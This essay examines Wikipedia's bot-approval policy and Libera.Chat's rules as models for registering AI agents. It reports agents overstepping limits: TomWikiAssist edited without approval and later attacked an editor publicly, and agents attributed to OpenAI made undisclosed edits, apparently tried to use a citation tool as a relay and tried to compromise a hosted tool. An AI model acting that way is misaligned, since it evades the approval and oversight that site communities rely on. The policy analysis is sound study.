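# Wikipedia's bot policy as a model for registering and identifying AI agents

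## Wikipedia's bots, their operators and today's AI agents

A Wikipedia bot is a program that edits the encyclopedia, or takes other logged actions such as uploading files, without a human deciding each step. Anyone may edit Wikipedia, but the English edition's bot policy allows a bot to run only if volunteers have approved it for a stated task, its account is clearly identified as a bot's, and an identifiable editor, called the operator, is responsible for what it does. Whether the same conditions could work for AI agents that browse, write and buy things across the open web depends on what each condition achieves on Wikipedia and how much of that success is due to circumstances particular to Wikipedia.

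Bots have edited Wikipedia since 2002, mostly doing tedious work. ClueBot NG, launched in 2010, uses a neural network trained on past vandalism to find and undo new vandalism. InternetArchiveBot repairs dead links to outside pages. By June 2024, ClueBot NG had made about 6.4 million edits and InternetArchiveBot 5.2 million, according to Wikipedia's list of bots by number of edits. Other bots deliver newsletters or archive old discussions. A few have written articles in bulk. Lsjbot had produced a million short articles across several language editions by 2013, and bots created most of the 6.1 million articles in the Cebuano edition, the second largest Wikipedia after the English.

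English Wikipedia had 305 bot accounts in December 2025, according to Wikipedia's page on Wikipedians, or roughly one for every thousand accounts that had edited in the previous month. Bots made 11 million of the 62 million edits to English Wikipedia in 2025, about 18%, according to Wikipedia's statistics page. They made 27% of edits across all the language editions and 39% across all the projects of the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia and its sister sites.

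The small number of bots matters as much as how many edits they make, because a volunteer could read through a list of 305 bots in an afternoon and recognise many of the operators by name. A list of AI agents might be thousands of times longer, and Wikipedia's experience doesn't show whether the same practices would work at that scale.

### Why bots have rules of their own

Wikipedia's editors hold bots to a higher standard than people for three reasons, which they wrote into the bot policy. Bots can edit far faster, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and a bot that malfunctions or is misused can cause severe disruption.

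A bot's speed and low visibility together let its mistakes accumulate. Unless its operator has explicit approval for more, a bot is normally limited to twenty edits a minute, or 1,200 an hour. If one edit in fifty is wrong, the bot leaves 24 mistakes an hour on pages across the site. Few people are watching, because the default list of recent changes leaves out the edits of approved bots. A person making the same kind of mistake would probably be told after a handful of edits. Since nobody can check every edit a bot makes, Wikipedia's volunteers examine the program and its operator closely beforehand.

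These are the terms of the bot policy as it read in May 2024. In March 2026, editors adopted a guideline that bars text generated by large language models from new and existing articles, as Adair reported in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026). Editors may still use a model's suggestions to polish their own writing, provided that they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. The guideline governs content and does not change the bot policy, but an agent that writes article text now faces it before any question of bot approval arises.

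### Who does what

A bot's operator is the person who runs it. Prospective operators should be editors in good standing who have experience with the kind of work they want to automate. They describe the task in a public application, called a request for approval, and the Bot Approvals Group decides on it. The community chooses the group's members, who are volunteers with technical skills.

After approving a bot, the Bot Approvals Group asks a bureaucrat, an editor with the power to change what other accounts may do, to add the bot flag to its account. The flag lifts some of the software's limits and hides the bot's edits from the default list of recent changes. Any administrator may block an account that runs automated tasks without approval, and does not need to ask the group first. In December 2025, there were 16 bureaucrats and 825 administrators.

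Headbomb, an editor whose comparison appears in the policy, likens an approval to a driving licence. Driving without one is an offence however well you drive, and holding one is no excuse for speeding. For an operator, the whole arrangement comes down to five duties:

1. Get approval from the Bot Approvals Group for each task before the bot starts on it.
2. Label the bot, by running it from a separate account whose name makes the automation obvious.
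3. Name the operator on the bot's user page, where anyone with a complaint can find out whom to write to.
4. Answer for damage, which means repairing what the bot breaks and replying civilly to people who ask about it.
5. Stop when told, whether the order comes as a block or as the loss of the approval.

All of these duties fall on a person, the bot's operator. The policy classes a bot's account as an alternative account of its operator, so for most purposes the community treats the bot's edits as the operator's own. Only the last duty can be enforced without the operator's cooperation, because Wikipedia's software rejects edits from a blocked account. The others depend on an operator who can be reached and who has a reputation on the site to lose.

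### How AI agents differ from bots

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions itself, such as browsing, writing or buying. One agent may involve several parties. A developer builds the model or the agent, a deployer offers or runs it, and a user gives it a task. Any of them might be the operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs the agent and answers for what it does.

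One such agent began editing English Wikipedia as TomWikiAssist in the first week of March 2026, without bot approval. *TomWikiAssist*, a post on The Wikipedian, a blog about the encyclopedia, describes the case. The agent edited articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting and created several new ones. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the prose as machine-written and flagged it on March 6. The agent then disclosed that it ran on Claude, a language model from Anthropic, and OpenClaw, software that lets a model act on its own. An editor blocked the account soon afterwards.

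TomWikiAssist differs most clearly from ClueBot NG in the breadth of its task. Its operator told it to edit Wikipedia, but the agent chose the articles and made the changes without human approval, according to Gizmodo, which cited the agent's own blog. An applicant for bot approval has to state precisely what the bot will do. "Repair dead links" meets that standard because a reviewer can picture nearly every edit that will follow, whereas "edit Wikipedia" gives the reviewer almost nothing to assess.

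Agents are also harder to predict than bots. Wikipedia's volunteers have mostly kept bots away from work that calls for judgement. For instance, an unsupervised bot may not normally correct spelling, because its author can rarely foresee every case where the apparent mistake is right. The policy makes exceptions for tasks such as fighting vandalism, where the community can accept a known rate of false alarms. ClueBot NG's neural network doesn't make it an agent, because its response to an edit it classifies as vandalism is known in advance, even though nobody can predict which edits those will be.

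It was unclear what kinds of actions TomWikiAssist might take. When an editor returned after the block to ask what the account was for, the agent gave a long answer that included the full name of a person it described as its operator. It later posted a complaint on its talk page against one of the human editors, citing Wikipedia's rules on civility and harassment. A trial run of its article edits would have given little warning of either action.

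Volunteers at Libera.Chat, a network of text chat rooms, have responded to this kind of conduct with a rule. Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) sets out that people should assume a language model is capable of any action allowed by its harness, the software that connects it to its tools. People would then judge an agent by what it has access to rather than what it is meant to do, which seems safer when the agent has an open-ended task.

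The remaining difference is that a Wikipedia bot works on Wikipedia, where an administrator can stop it, while an AI agent can also act on other sites. After editors had taken away TomWikiAssist's last editing rights, the agent published its version of events on a blog hosted by GitHub, a site for sharing code, and posted about the affair on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Wikipedia's administrators had no say over either. That same year, people were deploying other OpenClaw agents to Libera.Chat, whose rules forbid bots to join a channel without permission from the people who run it. Emails from several of these agents' operators suggested that they thought the rules did not apply to their software. Neither Wikipedia nor Libera.Chat had any authority over what happened on the other's site.

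A large company can cause the same problem as a hobbyist. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation published an investigation into agents run by OpenAI (Greig, *Wikimedia Foundation*, 2026). The agents had made edits to Wikipedia pages that never went live, without the disclosure and approval that bots need. Some of the edits appeared designed to turn a citation tool into a relay for fetching data from other sites. Agents also tried and failed to compromise a public note-taking tool that the foundation hosts. A policy on automated editing covers the unapproved edits and part of the apparent attempt to use the citation tool as a relay, but it has little to do with the note-taking tool.

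The policy's three reasons for special rules apply unevenly to such agents. Speed matters less than it did. In the debate that The Wikipedian recounts, some editors observed that an agent can keep to a human's pace and volume and still cause concern, and TomWikiAssist did keep to that pace. A rule that identified agents by their editing speed would miss the ones that most resemble people. Scrutiny is more complicated, because an agent without a bot flag gets as much attention as any new editor, but its text may be fluent enough to pass a casual check. The danger of malfunction or misuse has grown, since an agent can do more kinds of things in more places.

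### Registry, identifier and approval

Discussions of how to keep track of AI agents can easily confuse registries, identifiers and approvals, which can exist separately. A registry is a maintained list that links agents to facts about them, most importantly who operates them. An agent identifier is a mark that an agent carries in its interactions. Others can read it and, if it has a cryptographic signature, check it. An approval is a decision to let an agent do a particular thing.

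Headbomb's driving licence analogy helps here if it is extended to include number plates and the government's register of vehicles and their keepers. The number plate is the identifier, the register is the registry, and the licence is the approval. A witness can note down a plate without knowing whose car it is, and the car stays on the register if its keeper loses the licence.

A Wikipedia bot's account usually has an identifier in its name, the equivalent of a registry entry in the user page that names its operator, and a record of approval in its flag. Some bots lack one or more of these. The policy lets operators try out a bot on test pages from any account, at a low rate, so a bot can have permission without a label or an entry. Wikipedia's list of bots by number of edits includes some that have no flag. TomWikiAssist put a notice on its user page that an AI agent operated the account,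 which was a label of sorts, but it had no approval.

That notice also shows why it matters whether others can check an identifier. Only someone with the login for ClueBot NG's account can edit under that name, so a reader who sees it in a page's history knows which account acted and can look up its operator. Readers could not check the name TomWikiAssist gave for its operator in the same way. The Wikipedian raises the possibility that an agent might invent such a name. Even a reliable identifier is of little use without a registry, because a site can tell that the same agent has come back but has nobody to contact about it. If agents have no identifiers, a site may have a complete list of operators and still be unable to match any of them to the agent visiting it.

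Wikimedia recently introduced a modest form of bot identification that many sites recognise. By March 2026, its developers had created a user group called "Local bots", described on Wikipedia's tech news page. An account with bot approval on at least one Wikimedia wiki joins automatically and is exempt from the rate limits that the software applies to abusive scrapers, programs that copy pages in bulk. Membership doesn't change what the bot may do on any wiki, so each community still decides whether to approve it, though all of them recognise the account. Wikimedia can manage this across more than 800 active projects because they share one account system, which the open web lacks.

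## Which software counts as a bot

Before the Bot Approvals Group can judge a bot, somebody has to decide that it is one. Wikipedia's bot policy divides the software that people edit with into three categories:

- Bots need no further human decisions once their operators have launched them.
- Assisted editing, also called semi-automated editing, covers lower-speed tools that help an editor make decisions but leave the actual decision to the editor.
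- Scripts are personalised programs, usually in JavaScript, that may automate a process or may only improve Wikipedia's interface for the person using them.

Software is a bot if it edits without a person making the decision, and an assisted-editing tool if a person decides. ClueBot NG is a bot because it undoes vandalism by itself. A tool that shows a suspicious edit to a volunteer, who then chooses whether to undo it, counts as assisted editing even if the same neural network picked out the edit. "Script" is a looser category because it describes a kind of program rather than who decides. Most scripts only change how Wikipedia looks or works for one person and need no approval, but a script that edited on its own would be a bot.

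People who use assisted editing usually don't need approval, but those planning many edits should first check that other editors want them. A tool is more likely to count as a bot the faster it works, the more edits it makes and the less a person takes part. The Bot Approvals Group settles doubtful cases. Editors need approval to create articles or other pages for readers on a large scale, even when a person decides on each page. Editors never set a number for "large-scale", but nobody opposed a suggestion that it mean more than 25 or 50 pages.

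### Bot-like editing

A page's history records what changed and when, but not whether the editor thought about the change. Someone using an assisted-editing tool might save five hundred edits without reading them. The policy's rule on bot-like editing avoids this problem by judging edits by their effect.

The rule applies to high-speed or large-scale edits that either go against consensus or contain errors that an attentive person would not make. Editing quickly is not an offence in itself, particularly over a short period. Suppose an account replaces one spelling with another in 400 articles in an afternoon and alters direct quotations along the way. For the purpose of settling the dispute, it doesn't matter whether the account belongs to a bot, a person using a script or a person using no software. The editing has to stop, and an administrator may block the account if it doesn't.

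Some editors argued in early 2026 that this rule already covered AI agents, whatever technology they ran on. The Wikipedian reports that one of them also addressed the suspicion that TomWikiAssist was really a person posing as an agent, and saw no meaningful difference in how Wikipedia should proceed.

The wording of the rule only partly supports them, because it covers disruptive edits only if they are also fast or numerous. Even at one edit every ten minutes, an agent that never stops will make 144 edits a day and more than 4,000 a month, which could well count as large-scale. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed the March 2026 guideline on language models, told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". An agent that made five plausible edits a day would escape the rule on bot-like editing. It would still be a bot by definition if nobody decided on those edits, but other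 editors couldn't tell from its pace. They suspected that HermeneuticMind was a bot, but the account ignored warnings and never disclosed what it was.

### What needs no approval

Operators need no approval for light testing on test pages such as the sandbox, or for software that edits only their own user and talk pages without causing disruption. Programs that only read Wikipedia are also exempt, because the approval requirement covers only logged actions. They still may not download a substantial part of the encyclopedia by requesting pages one at a time, and their operators should use bulk copies of the database instead.

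These exemptions make sense if a program can do little harm in the places where it runs, but that assumption is safer for a link-repairing bot than for an agent. TomWikiAssist gave its operator's name and posted its complaint about an editor on its own talk page, where software may edit without approval as long as it isn't disruptive.

OpenAI's agents raise a similar doubt about sandboxes, which keep bad text away from readers but may not keep an agent away from the software behind the page. The agents made most of their edits to Wikimedia projects in sandboxes, according to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026). But a few edits changed the configuration of the citation tool that the agents may have been trying to use as a relay.

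Reading in bulk can also do harm. The same agents crawled millions of pages and sent millions of requests for data, mostly to Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts, and Wikimedia Commons, its media library. The Wikimedia Foundation suspects that the load contributed to a partial failure of Wikidata's query service in May. The approval process would never have examined this traffic, because reading a page is not a logged action, however many requests a program sends.

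### The TomWikiAssist case

Bryan Jacobs, the chief technology officer of the financial modelling company Covexent, operated TomWikiAssist. He told a reporter that important material was missing from Wikipedia and that the agent could probably do a decent job of adding it, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026). Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that he instructed the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting.

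The agent's own account is consistent with this. In *The Interrogation*, a blog post of March 12, TomWikiAssist wrote that Jacobs had "set a general direction" and learned of the edits only when Wikipedia's editors did. It said the articles it had chosen included Long Bets (a site for wagers on long-range predictions), Constitutional AI and scalable oversight (both approaches to making AI systems safe). An agent's description of its own workings is weak evidence, but if this one is right, TomWikiAssist was plainly a bot under the policy, because its operator launched it and no person made any decision after that.

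Accounts differ on how long and how much the agent edited. The agent wrote that it had been editing "for weeks" and "at scale". According to The Wikipedian's dates, it had been active for at most six days when volunteers flagged its work, and it had edited at a human pace. The Wikipedian's chronology seems more reliable, since its author went through the talk pages where the events happened. The claim "at scale" is harder to check, but the case against the agent didn't depend on it.

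According to ForkLog, the agent disclosed what it was as soon as SecretSpectre, the editor who first noticed its articles, contacted it. It also admitted that it had no bot approval, and later said this was because the approval process was slow. Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, then blocked the account for running an unapproved bot. Editors also tried to stop the agent by posting a text string meant to trigger its model's safety features, but reports differ on whether this ever worked.

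Editors had little difficulty classifying the agent once it admitted what it was. Lebleu thought they were very lucky that it had operated openly. In its blog post, the agent called the block "fair" but complained that editors then asked who was behind the account and barely mentioned the edits.

Jacobs was less accepting, calling the ban an "overreaction" and objecting to the editors' efforts to find out who was operating the agent. He also said that he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience, so he may have had more to do with the angry blog posts than the headlines implied. That does not change how the policy classifies the account, because a suggestion about blogging afterwards did not put a person in charge of the edits. Who is responsible for choices that an operator leaves to an agent is a separate question.

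### The ban on text written by language models

404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reported that editors accepted the guideline on language models on March 20. Volunteers had flagged TomWikiAssist two weeks earlier. The guideline makes an exception for editors who use a model to polish their own writing. It makes another for those who use one to help translate an article into English, if they know the original language well enough to check the result.

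Quartz and Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* report the vote as 40 to 2, while Gadget Review's *Wikipedia Editors Fire Back at AI Slop with AI-Generated Content Ban* (2026) reports it as 44 to 2. Adair describes a discussion among more than forty editors, which is consistent with either count.

The rule in force when TomWikiAssist was editing barred people only from using a model to write new articles from scratch. The agent's new articles broke that older rule, but its changes to existing articles did not. Press coverage tended to conflate the agent's block with the new guideline. Malwarebytes dated the guideline to March 2025, a year too early, which would make it one of the rules the agent broke. According to Beutler Ink, the case did not prompt the new guideline, although the timing linked the two in many people's minds.

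The guideline governs content and the bot policy governs a way of editing, so an editor can break either without breaking the other. A person who copies a chatbot's paragraph into an article violates the guideline but is not running a bot. An agent that repairs dead links without approval violates the bot policy, even if it adds no prose. If TomWikiAssist resumed today, it would break both, and bot approval would not entitle it to write articles.

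Enforcing the guideline and the bot policy also takes different evidence. For the guideline, editors need to know where the text came from. The guideline warns against relying on writing style alone, because some people naturally write like a language model. For the bot policy, editors need to know whether a person decided on the edits. Human-looking prose would not settle that, since an agent could be pasting in sentences that its operator wrote.

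In a vote that ended on February 15, 2026, the German Wikipedia's community adopted a broader content ban, prohibiting text that language models had created or edited, by 208 votes to 108. The ban also covers discussion pages, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). It would have covered TomWikiAssist's talk-page replies as well as its articles, but would not apply to an agent that only moved or deleted existing text.

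A rule of this kind would be of little use in a registry of AI agents. The registry would record who runs a piece of software, and each site could still decide whether to accept text from a language model.

### Libera.Chat's rule

Libera.Chat's volunteers began with looser rules than Wikipedia's. Their earlier guidelines allowed language models on the network as long as people knew when they were dealing with one, and asked anyone running an interactive model in somebody else's channel to get permission. In May 2026 a general meeting unanimously approved stricter terms. *Monthly General Meeting, May 2026* (moonmoon, 2026) contains the full text.

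Ordinary bots remain welcome if they carry a label, have an administrator others can reach, and have permission to join each channel. For bots that run on language models, the channel's operators must also have opted in, and the bot's administrator or someone who has agreed to stand in must be present in every channel the bot joins.

Staff assume that a model may do anything its harness allows, so they don't count a prompt as a safeguard. If an administrator tells a model never to enter a channel uninvited but leaves the "join" command available, staff will treat it as a bot that might join channels by itself. Removing the command would solve the problem, so the rule gives administrators a reason to build limits into the software instead of relying on the model to follow a prompt.

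According to minutes that Libera.Chat published, members at the July meeting reaffirmed that software able to "wander" around the network should stay banned. They decided against naming offending programs in the policy because they believed that agents and their operators tend to assume they are exempt if a list of examples doesn't include them. They put off any change to the policy until January 2027 and agreed to clarify the public guidance in the meantime.

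Libera.Chat's *Frequently Asked Questions* now gives the clearest version of the test. A connection is unacceptable if the model can take actions that no human initiated. Staff explain that if a model can alter its own configuration, they cannot trust it to stay within the rules. Under this test, they would have needed to know only what OpenClaw allowed a model to do, not what Jacobs told TomWikiAssist to do.

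Besides capacity, Libera.Chat considers whether a bot is driven by a language model. A bot's operator may ask staff for permission to let a conventional bot roam the network, but the guidance offers no such option for bots driven by language models. Even a model that only reads messages needs permission from the channel's operators, because staff treat its reading as public logging. Staff make no exception for a model said to run on somebody's own computer, because they cannot reasonably verify that it does. Wikipedia can be less strict about reading because its pages are public.

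### Three definitions for a registry

A registry for the open web would need its own rule for which software to cover. It could define the software by technology and cover anything that runs on an AI model. It could use degree of autonomy, as Wikipedia does, and cover anything that acts without a person deciding each step. Or it could use capacity and cover anything able to act on systems that belong to other people. The three definitions give different results for four common cases.

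| Example | Technology | Degree of autonomy | Capacity to act on others' systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that makes five edits a day | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A person pasting a model's output into a website | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A browser assistant that asks before each click | Covered | Not covered, if the person really decides | Covered |
| A read-only crawler | Covered only if it uses an AI model | Covered | Covered only if reading counts as acting |

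A definition based on technology is the easiest to state and the least useful. It would include everyone who pastes a chatbot's answer into a web form, though a site would learn nothing about them from a registry that it couldn't learn from their own accounts. It would also exclude a conventional crawler that was overwhelming a server.

Classifying software by its degree of autonomy works well for the slow agent and the person pasting text. It works less well for the browser assistant, because a user might read the first ten requests for confirmation carefully and approve the next hundred with little thought. The same software would then have gone from assisting an editor to acting almost as a bot. On Wikipedia, the Bot Approvals Group can examine a doubtful tool and talk to the person using it. A registry that covered millions of users could hardly do the same, and would mostly have to rely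 on users' own reports of how carefully they reviewed each request.

Capacity is easier to assess at that scale, since a registry could examine a product once and apply the result to everyone who runs it with the same permissions. Taken literally, though, the definition is far too broad, because it would cover an ordinary web browser, which can buy things and post messages on other people's systems when its user clicks a button.

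Libera.Chat's guidance includes the missing condition, that the software could act without a human initiating the action. A browser assistant would then fall outside the registry if the program itself blocked every click until the user confirmed it. It would need to be registered if the confirmation were only an instruction to the model, or a setting the user could switch off. This seems the best available boundary because it depends on what the software can do unattended, not on how attentive somebody was on a particular day. However, operators would have to register some agents that always ask first in practice.

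Crawlers remain hard to classify because they run unattended but change nothing on the sites they visit. Wikipedia lets programs read without approval but restricts how they do it. A registry could likewise list a crawler's operator without requiring approval for its tasks, so that an overloaded site would know whom to contact. If a registry had excluded crawlers, the Wikimedia Foundation would have had no entry to consult about the millions of requests it received from OpenAI's agents.

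## Approval before a bot may run

Once a program counts as a bot, its operator has to request approval on a public page where any editor can ask questions.

### From request to flag

In March 2024 an editor called Bsoyka applied to run a bot that would change "NFL Draft" to "NFL draft" in links across English Wikipedia. Editors had already agreed to use a lowercase "d" in the name of American football's annual selection of new players, but tens of thousands of links still had a capital. The request is listed with similar ones in Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval*.

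Reviewers consider the applicant as well as the program. Wikipedia sets no formal minimum of experience, but according to its page *Not ready to be a bot operator*, the community expects applicants to know the site's processes and norms, and reviewers may close a request early if the applicant doesn't. The group denied BsoykaBot's first request in 2022 and approved its second in January 2024, so Bsoyka had some record by then.

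An operator's poor record can outweigh working code. In February 2024, the operator of a bot that updated figures for Slovak towns applied to run a task nearly identical to one for which the bot had already lost approval. One member of the group recalled being uneasy about the original request, whether or not the code was correct, because the operator might not meet duties such as communicating with other editors.

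Applicants use a standard form to describe the task and state whether the bot will run automatically or under supervision, how often it will run and roughly how many pages it will affect. Bsoyka's bot would run automatically. It would first work through a list of 46,276 pages at 1,000 a day, to avoid flooding the lists that editors use to follow changes, and then run weekly. Bsoyka also published the source code, though operators may keep theirs private.

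The form has a space for links to discussions in which other editors supported the task. Bsoyka linked to the debate about capital letters. Agreement among a few editors on a little-read talk page may not be enough, because such agreements have often led to controversy once more editors heard about them. Wikipedia's bot policy therefore encourages operators to post notices where affected editors will see them.

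If the task looks reasonable, a member of the group usually authorises a short trial. Bsoyka waited thirty days for permission to run a trial of 50 edits. During a trial, the operator has to supervise the bot, review its edits and repair any mistakes. The bot should run slowly enough for others to check its work. The group can then approve the task, extend the trial or decline the request.

A trial can expose a gap in the description of a bot's task as well as a problem with its program, as AussieBot's did in 2023. The bot was supposed to label very short articles as "stubs" if nobody had rated them, but an editor noticed that it was replacing existing ratings. The operator explained that some groups of editors had rated these articles while others hadn't, and asked what the bot should do in such cases.

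Reviewers may approve a simple, uncontroversial task without a trial, especially if they trust the operator. They may also quickly decline a controversial task. After an approval, a bureaucrat adds the bot flag unless the account already has it.

### What a bot has to show

Under the bot policy, an operator should demonstrate that the bot:

- is harmless
- is useful
- uses no more of the site's resources than it needs
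- does only work that has consensus behind it
- follows Wikipedia's other policies and guidelines
- explains itself clearly in edit summaries and messages.

The weight each test carries in practice is less clear. In *Factors Influencing Approval of Wikipedia Bots*, Dalgali and Crowston analysed the discussions of 100 bots, collected in spring 2019. They found phrases such as "looks good" in discussions that ended in approval and "can't cope" in those that ended in refusal, and took both as signs that reviewers cared about usefulness. None of the most common phrases concerned harmlessness.

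Reviewers may well check for harm when they read the trial edits, even if they don't use the word. One of Dalgali and Crowston's examples of usefulness is a bot whose operator reported 52 trial edits and no errors, which is equally good evidence that the bot was harmless.

### Why approval covers a task

The group approves a bot for a particular task, and the bot may not do anything else. Reviewers have examined only the edits described in the request, and other editors who support one kind of edit may not support another. Bots can also gain new functions over time, as Zheng, Albano and colleagues observe in *The Roles Bots Play in Wikipedia*, so an approval for the bot as a whole would then cover work that nobody had reviewed.

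One account can therefore hold many approvals. In February 2013, Adam Shoreland applied for approval of Addbot's 32nd task, removing links between language editions that Wikidata had made redundant. Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, report that the group approved the task within two days. The following month, Addbot removed links that other bots had added in 146,614 places on English Wikipedia, without major objections.

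An operator can fix bugs or make small improvements without asking again, but completely new tasks usually need a new request. For example, if a bot archives one group's discussions, its operator can change how old a discussion must be before the bot archives it. To archive another group's page, the operator should probably apply again, though approval might come quickly. A bot approved to remove deleted categories from articles would also need new approval to remove deleted files.

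Operators sometimes exceed their approval. Geiger and Halfaker mention a developer on the German Wikipedia who expanded a bot beyond its approved task, causing a controversy that the community had to resolve.

### Bots with administrator rights

Some bots need an administrator's powers, such as deleting pages or blocking users. Because these bots could do much more damage, their operators face a stricter version of the same process:

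1. The operator must already be an administrator.
2. The operator must show that the community wants the bot, through a discussion in a prominent forum before making the request.
3. Any administrator or member of the Bot Approvals Group may ask to see code that the operator has kept private.
4. The operator tests the bot without administrator rights if practical, or from the operator's own account with its edits clearly marked.
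5. A bureaucrat makes a final check that enough people knew about the discussion and supported the bot.

Operators must also watch these bots closely during development and trials, including after code updates, and shut them down at the first sign of a mistake. An operator who loses administrator rights normally loses them for the bot as well. So nobody can give a bot powers they don't hold themselves, which would be a sensible rule for AI agents too.

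### HagermanBot

In 2006 many people left comments on Wikipedia's talk pages without signing them, so readers couldn't easily tell who had written what, or when. Wikipedia had a guideline that people should sign, and some volunteers added missing signatures by hand. An editor called Hagerman wrote a bot to add them automatically.

*The Lives of Bots* (Geiger, 2011) describes HagermanBot's approval and first days of operation. Hagerman applied on December 1. A member of the group asked for a proof of concept and an explanation of how the bot gathered its data, then approved it about 24 hours after the request. No other editor took part in the discussion. HagermanBot signed 790 comments on its first day and made slightly more than 5,000 edits over the next five days.

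Some early complaints were about bugs, which Hagerman fixed. But other people objected to the bot even when it worked as intended. Some found it embarrassing that a notice appeared as soon as they posted, before they could add a signature themselves. Others didn't want a program altering their comments at all.

An editor called Sensemaker preferred to sign by typing a name, without the date and time that Wikipedia's automatic signature adds. HagermanBot treated these comments as unsigned. Hagerman agreed within ten minutes to exempt Sensemaker from the bot, but reversed the decision after another editor argued that discussions needed timestamps.

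When people questioned Hagerman's right to do this, Hagerman pointed to the approval. The bot's supporters thought anyone who disliked it should try to change the guideline. Critics replied that people had accepted an occasional correction from another editor, but a program correcting everyone immediately was different. Hagerman ended the dispute with Sensemaker by letting people opt out.

The reviewer had checked that the bot was technically sound, and a guideline supported the task, but neither showed whether people would accept such thorough enforcement. A longer discussion might have helped, but many objectors probably had no reason to read bot requests until a bot edited their comments. A trial of 50 signatures might not have helped either, because people were partly objecting to the bot doing this to everybody.

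The quick approval was probably not to blame, because Addbot's took only a day longer and its much larger run went well. Addbot removed hidden links that no longer served a purpose, whereas Hagerman's bot changed what people had written. Shoreland had also sought approval from other language editions and set up a page where editors could follow the work. Reviewers can find faulty code in advance, but they are much less likely to anticipate an objection that arises only when a bot runs at full scale, particularly if the people who would object aren't in the discussion.

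### How many requests succeed

English Wikipedia's reviewers handle few requests. From September 3, 2023 to April 1, 2024, 45 requests closed, a rate of a little under 80 a year, according to the lists in Wikipedia's bot requests for approval. Reviewers approved 30 and denied three, nine expired, and operators withdrew three. Requests expire when operators don't supply information or test results, so applicants are more likely to drop out than to be refused.

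Wikidata has a similar process but approves a larger share of requests. *Approving Automation* (Farda-Sarbas, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) examined 681 requests from October 2012 to July 2018, about 120 a year. The community approved 600 (88%), and an average of five people took part in each request. Requests failed mainly because the operator hadn't specified the task well enough or because the community couldn't agree on how the bot should work. Wikidata's structured entries may also be easier for a program to edit than an encyclopedia's prose.

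The time a request takes varies widely. On April 25, 2024, English Wikipedia had 14 unresolved requests, four of them more than ten months old. Reviewers cause some delays and operators cause others. In 2023, Primefac, a member of the Bot Approvals Group, waited more than seven weeks for another member to authorise a trial of Primefac's bot. DoggoBot's operator got permission for a trial in six days but still hadn't completed it ten months later.

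### Would approval work for AI agents?

The argument for using a similar process for AI agents depends on four premises:

1. An operator can state the agent's task in advance.
2. A trial predicts how the agent will behave later.
3. Reviewers can keep up with requests.
4. Whoever grants approval controls access.

These assumptions are mostly reasonable for a bot that repairs links on Wikipedia, but much less so for a general-purpose agent that a company offers to the public. Such an agent might book a train for one person and dispute a bill for another, and the company might update its model at any time.

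**Stating the task.** Nobody can list a general-purpose agent's tasks in advance, because its users haven't thought of them yet. A description broad enough to cover them all would be as uninformative as TomWikiAssist's instruction to edit Wikipedia. The Slovak bot's operator had a smaller version of this problem, and said in defense of the new request that the original one had combined several tasks with a looser specification. A company could restrict an agent to one job, such as repairing links, and describe it precisely. The premise would then hold, but the agent would no longer be general-purpose.

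A short trial is weak evidence about rare mistakes, even for a conventional bot. If a bot makes errors at random on 1% of pages, it has about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of completing 50 trial edits without one. If it then edited all 46,276 pages on Bsoyka's list, it would make about 460 mistakes. An error-free trial of 50 edits rules out only error rates above about 6%, with 95% confidence.

Reviewers can accept this because a conventional bot's mistakes usually follow a pattern, its code is often available to read, and the program that passed the trial is the one that will run. Reading an agent's code reveals much less, since most of its behaviour depends on the model. A trial also covers only the requests that testers thought to make.

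Updates make the trial even less informative. On Wikipedia, whether an operator has to apply again depends mainly on whether the task has changed. In February 2024, an operator applied to take over reporting possible copyright violations from an older bot. The new bot's code was a complete rewrite, but a reviewer thought the request looked fine apart from an outstanding agreement on data access, partly because the bot replaced one that already existed. This is sensible when people can compare the new program's output with the old one's. But an AI agent with a new model could perform the same stated task while behaving differently in situations that nobody had compared.

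A registry could require a new trial after every update, much as Wikipedia requires bot operators to watch administrator bots after changing their code. But the developer might update the model without telling the operator, who would then have no reason to arrange a trial.

A registry that received 10,000 applications a year would have nearly 130 times as many as English Wikipedia's reviewers closed in 2023–24. If each agent were updated monthly and needed a new trial each time, that would add 120,000 trials a year. Automated tests could do some of this work, but they couldn't show whether the people affected wanted the agent to do the task, the question HagermanBot's reviewer missed.

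English Wikipedia's caseload is small, and many of the applicants are also familiar. Of the 30 approvals in the lists, 25 went to bots that had applied before, and three bots received 14 of them. A public registry would get far more applications from applicants its reviewers don't know.

The Bot Approvals Group has limited control over which bots edit Wikipedia, because a bot can edit from an ordinary account without approval. AussieBot apparently did so before its trial, and another bot posted an automatic notice about it. TomWikiAssist edited for days without applying. Administrators can enforce the approval requirement by blocking an unapproved bot, but somebody has to notice it first, which may take a long time. Farda-Sarbas and colleagues cite research on Wikidata which found that unidentified bots had made more than a million edits previously attributed to people.

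Administrator rights are different, because the software prevents accounts that lack them from deleting pages. On the open web, a registry could control access this way only if each site checked for approval before letting an agent act. Otherwise, an agent that failed its review could still act.

### Three ways to change what reviewers approve

One response to these problems is to approve operators once instead of reviewing every task. This would save the most work, and experienced operators on Wikipedia already get something close to it. Formally, though, the Bot Approvals Group has authority over bots but not over their operators. An operator's good record is also useful evidence only to the extent that the operator controls what the software does, and TomWikiAssist's operator apparently left nearly everything to the agent. OpenAI would presumably have passed any reasonable check of its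 identity and competence, but its agents still edited Wikipedia without approval.

Reviewers could instead concentrate on high-risk actions. Wikipedia partly does this by letting operators test bots in sandboxes while imposing extra conditions on bots that can delete pages. A registry might let agents read pages and prepare drafts freely but require a review before they could transfer large sums or delete other people's records. Reviewers would then have more time for each case.

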